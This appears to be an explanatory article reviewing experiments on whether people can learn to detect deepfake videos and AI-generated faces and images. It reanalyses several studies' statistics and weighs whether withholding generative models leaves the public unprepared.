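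## Do people also learn to spot deepfake videos and newer AI images?

After Deep Angel, Groh's team built a second website, the Detect Fakes video site, to test whether people could recognise deepfake videos. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the site, with 15,016 participants in total. In the first experiment, people watched two ten-second clips side by side, a deepfake and the original video of the same person, and picked the deepfake. The site then revealed the answer, as the earlier detection game had done with erasures. People's accuracy did not measurably improve over the first ten pairs (p = 0.112). If nobody was learning, chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the one observed about one time in nine.

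The experiment was large enough to detect a gain like Deep Angel's. Of the 5,524 participants, 882 saw at least ten pairs, so the difference between first-pair and tenth-pair accuracy would have a standard error of roughly two points. A rise of ten points would have been clear, but a rise of two or three might not have been. Groh and colleagues do not report the size or direction of the trend. The design also lowered late scores slightly, because everyone's ninth pair played upside down, as did their fourth or fifth, and people were 5.6 points less accurate on upside-down pairs. If the analysis did not adjust for this, it could have missed a gain of one or two points.

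Because both clips showed the same person in the same place, nobody could spot the fake by recognising where a picture came from, as Deep Angel's players might have done. The team also chose the videos from the 3 per cent of deepfakes that its own detection program had most confidently misclassified, and left out any with obvious flickering, while Deep Angel's pool included plenty of clumsy erasures. The deepfakes came from a collection made with seven techniques, whereas a single program made every erasure in Deep Angel and often left the same marks. The video result shows that ten rounds with answers do not always make people better at spotting fakes, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

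Participants in the second experiment saw one video at a time and were told that half were deepfakes. After each answer, the site showed them the estimate of the best detection program from a large public contest and let them revise their answer. Groh and colleagues do not mention revealing the true answer, so participants apparently saw only the program's estimate, which was correct for about 80 per cent of the videos. Before seeing that estimate, 304 paid recruits were right 66 per cent of the time and 9,188 ordinary visitors were right 69 per cent of the time.

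Overall accuracy again stayed flat (p = 0.433), but the recruits' answers changed. With each video they became 0.9 percentage points more likely to answer "deepfake". By the twentieth they were about 18 points better at recognising deepfakes and 18 points worse at recognising real videos. They had been too trusting and became less so, but they did not get better at telling the two apart. Scoring only the deepfakes would have made this shift look like a large improvement in detection.

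### Does feedback teach, or does explanation?

Geissler and colleagues came closest to testing Deep Angel's claim on modern images. One group judged five real and five AI-generated images and found out after each guess whether they were right. That group and another that had not practised then took a test with new images and no feedback. The group that had practised recognised 60.0 per cent of the fakes, compared with 61.3 per cent for the group that had not. Both groups recognised 84 per cent of the real images.

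Another group saw much the same five fakes, each with a sentence pointing out its flaw, such as a saucer floating under a cup. They then recognised 74.3 per cent of the fakes in the test. People could evidently learn something from the pictures, but not just from being told whether their guesses were right. People who had to find the same flaws themselves within 30 seconds recognised only 65.7 per cent, which was not significantly better than no training.

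The annotated examples may have made people worse at recognising real images. Those who saw them recognised 80 per cent, four percentage points fewer than the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the test was inconclusive, and the data are compatible with a drop of as much as nine points. After two weeks, the trained group's advantage at spotting fakes had shrunk from 13 points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant.

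### Training on faces

Most other training studies use portraits of people who do not exist, many made by the generative adversarial networks StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, gave 95 people a lesson halfway through a test of 32 faces, while 89 others took a coffee break. The lesson taught them to check each face region by region for faults such as mismatched earrings. Afterwards the trained group was right 71.1 per cent of the time and the other group 68.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

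That small difference is the net result of two larger ones in opposite directions. Trained people recognised 79 per cent of the fakes, compared with 58 per cent for the control group, but only 63 per cent of the real faces, compared with 78 per cent. Most of the improvement on fakes came from StyleGAN2 faces, on which the trained group rose from 25 to 63 per cent. They already recognised 89 per cent of the faces from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator, so they had little room to improve. But each half of the test had only four faces of each type.

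Chen, Seo and colleagues trained 237 people in one of three ways for *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025). Some studied typical flaws, some looked at fake faces beside real ones of the same sex or ethnicity, and some did both. All three groups improved. Overall, recognition of fakes rose from 52 to 71 per cent after one session, while recognition of real faces fell from 64 to 59 per cent. A second session brought no further improvement. People who studied only flaws, and so saw no real faces in training, ended up recognising just 54 per cent of real faces. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, though Rehman's control group barely changed (68.1 to 68.3 per cent).

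Chen and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Hany Farid in which people judged 128 faces and received feedback after each one. A short tutorial beforehand raised accuracy by about ten points, but accuracy did not improve during the test, so people again seem to have learned very little from feedback alone.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested ordinary volunteers and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some of each group took a five-minute course with examples of flaws and ten practice faces with feedback. One test used the same two-picture format as the detection game, in which general suspicion doesn't help. In another, faces appeared one at a time, and trained super-recognisers caught 64 per cent of the fakes, compared with 41 per cent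 for untrained ones. Trained volunteers caught 51 per cent and untrained volunteers 31 per cent. The published averages for sensitivity and bias imply that accuracy on real faces was about 63 per cent for both trained and untrained super-recognisers, and roughly five points lower for trained volunteers than for untrained ones.

With two faces side by side, the benefit of training shrank by more than half, to 10 percentage points for super-recognisers (54 to 64 per cent) and 6 for ordinary volunteers (42 to 48), who still did no better than guessing. Without training, ordinary volunteers did worse than guessing because the fakes looked more real to them than the photographs did.

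A newer method directs people's attention to overall qualities that differ between AI and human faces, rather than to flaws. Amy Dawel of the Australian National University, whose team uses this method, says in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that looking for sixth fingers or odd earrings has had limited success. All 45 people in the team's experiment improved, and their mean accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at about 50 per cent or below. A second group in a different country improved just as much, according to ANU's article of the same title.

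### A lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), again including Groh, report a more encouraging result in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. In 2024 an expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. These images showed whole scenes as well as portraits, and each fake had a real counterpart with similar content. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 points from 72 per cent, mainly because recognition of real images rose 14 points.

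Their own figures point to a smaller gain, mostly on fakes. One group of analysts (AB) judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group (BA) did the reverse. The reported 9 points is the interaction term in a regression, which is the difference between the two groups' improvements:

β₃ = (BA after − BA before) − (AB after − AB before)

The term mostly measures how much easier one set was than the other, because both groups had the lesson and its effect cancels out. If the lesson adds τ points and set A is δ points easier than set B, group BA improves by τ + δ and group AB by τ − δ. The difference between them is 2δ, which doesn't depend on τ.

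The lesson's effect is the difference in accuracy on the same images with and without it. According to the published coefficients, accuracy rose from 72 to 78 per cent on set A and from 68 to 73 per cent on set B. The average gain was about 5.5 points, with roughly 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. A separate analysis in the paper, which fits these figures better than the headline does, found that the analysts became better at telling AI-generated images from real ones (p = 0.003) and slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated.

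The lesson therefore seems to have worked without making the analysts worse at recognizing real images, which is unusual. It included real photographs with ordinary faults, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI. But there were only 32 analysts and no control group, and nobody tested the analysts again later.

The table gives percentages of correct answers without and with training. The figures for Kamali and colleagues are the recalculated ones.

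| Study | Comparison | Fakes | Real images | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues, annotated examples | Untrained and trained groups | 61 → 74 | 84 → 80 | 73 → 77 |
| Rehman and colleagues | Untrained and trained groups | 58 → 79 | 78 → 63 | 68 → 71 |
| Chen and colleagues, first session | Same people before and after | 52 → 71 | 64 → 59 | 58 → 65 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Same images before and after | 78 → 86 | 64 → 67 | 71 → 76 |

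Training that explains what to look for raised recognition of fakes by 8 to 21 points, but average accuracy by only 3 to 7.

### How well do people do without training?

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on portraits made with Midjourney v7, an image generator from 2025. They were right 54 per cent of the time overall, 56 per cent on real photographs and 52 per cent on fakes. People who played more than once improved only slightly, though Pavão does not say whether the site revealed the answers. The real and fake pictures matched much more closely than in Deep Angel, because Pavão used the captions of the real photographs as prompts for the fakes. Pavão also cites other studies that found people only slightly better than chance, including a 2025 experiment on images by Roca and colleagues.

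Pavão generated each picture several times and kept the most convincing version, so the 54 per cent figure applies to hard cases. People who post fakes online probably choose them in the same way. But because results depend on which pictures are chosen, it is risky to infer a trend across generators. Before training, Chen's participants recognised about 68 per cent of StyleGAN3 faces, while Gray's ordinary volunteers recognised 31 per cent. Kamali and colleagues note that members of the public were right about three-quarters of the time on a broader pool of images from 2024 generators.

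Edits to part of a photograph are closer to what Deep Angel did. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026), 59 people judged whether AI had modified each picture while their webcams tracked where they looked. In some of the pictures, software had replaced one object with another, such as a dog with a cat or a toaster. Based on the sample sizes, people looked at the changed area in 81 per cent of the trials with an edited picture, but judged only 49 per cent of those pictures correctly. People looked more at larger edits. Whether they recognised an edit as fake depended mostly on how plausible the new object was, so looking straight at a plausible replacement often did not help.

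Deep Angel's players had done better even on their first pair, but they knew that one of the two pictures was altered. Deng's software also checked for visible flaws and redid the pictures that had them, which would have removed many of the smears that revealed Deep Angel's edits. The study is small, its statistical model does not account for some pictures being harder than others, and Deng gives no accuracy for unedited pictures. The study also tested replaced objects, and since an erased object leaves nothing as odd as a toaster on a bed, erasures of similar quality might be even harder to spot.

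### Does withholding models leave people unprepared?

In the Deep Angel preprint, Groh and colleagues used their result to question how companies release AI models, citing Google and OpenAI. Google let anyone try BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, but withheld its discriminator. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, a model that writes long passages of text. Groh and colleagues warned against holding back such research, assuming that exposure can "vaccinate people from future manipulations".

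The warning is right only if people learn from seeing fakes and what they learn still works on images from the next generator. They must also find out in daily life which pictures were fake, and the benefit must outweigh the misuse that a release makes possible.

The evidence that exposure alone teaches people to spot fakes is weak. Rehman's control group saw 32 faces without feedback and did not improve. Chen and colleagues did find that people who remembered seeing deepfakes before the study scored 65 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for everyone else, but people who notice deepfakes may simply be more observant or know more about AI.

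Detection skills transfer between generators to some extent. Chen's participants trained only on StyleGAN3 faces, and Chen and colleagues write that the skill failed to carry over to StyleGAN2, but their figures suggest that some of it did. Before training, participants called about 36 per cent of both StyleGAN2 faces and real faces fake, so they could not tell them apart. After one session, they called about 59 per cent of StyleGAN2 faces and 41 per cent of real faces fake. Geissler's annotated examples came mostly from DALL-E 3 and helped with a test that included Midjourney images. The policy argument depends on training with today's fakes helping people spot tomorrow's. None of these experiments tested that, since StyleGAN2 is older than StyleGAN3, and DALL-E 3 and Midjourney are from the same period.

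Daily life sometimes provides feedback. In December 2025, as Kamali and colleagues recount, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Few fakes are checked this way, and Geissler's results suggest that learning a picture was fake does little to help people spot others unless someone also explains how to tell. News reports could explain this by pointing out the flaws, as Groh and colleagues hoped, though people would need reminders if the benefit fades within weeks.

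Greater suspicion also leads people to mistake more real faces for fakes, which is a bigger problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 faces someone sees online are fake. At the rates Rehman and colleagues measured, an untrained person would catch about 6 of them and mistake 214 real faces for fakes. A trained person would catch about 8 and mistake 364. People would probably be less suspicious outside an experiment in which half the faces are fake, but the extra false alarms could still outnumber the extra fakes caught.

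The case for restricting a powerful model is that people can misuse it from the day of its release, long before most others have learned to spot its fakes, and the company cannot recall downloaded copies. Forgers can also generate many pictures and use only the best, so their fakes may lack the flaws that people learn to spot. Delaying a release gives researchers time to build detectors and teach the public, but it achieves less once similar tools are easy to find. Rehman and colleagues list 14 online services that can generate faces, half of them free for at least basic use.

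Even if exposure prepares people, they do not need access to the model. Players of the detection game needed only pictures and answers, and Geissler's most successful group needed five annotated fakes. A company could publish such examples while keeping its model private. Groh and colleagues chose an odd example in BigGAN, since Google had already let the public generate images with it. Releasing a whole model helps researchers study it or build detectors, which is a better reason for openness than preparing the public.
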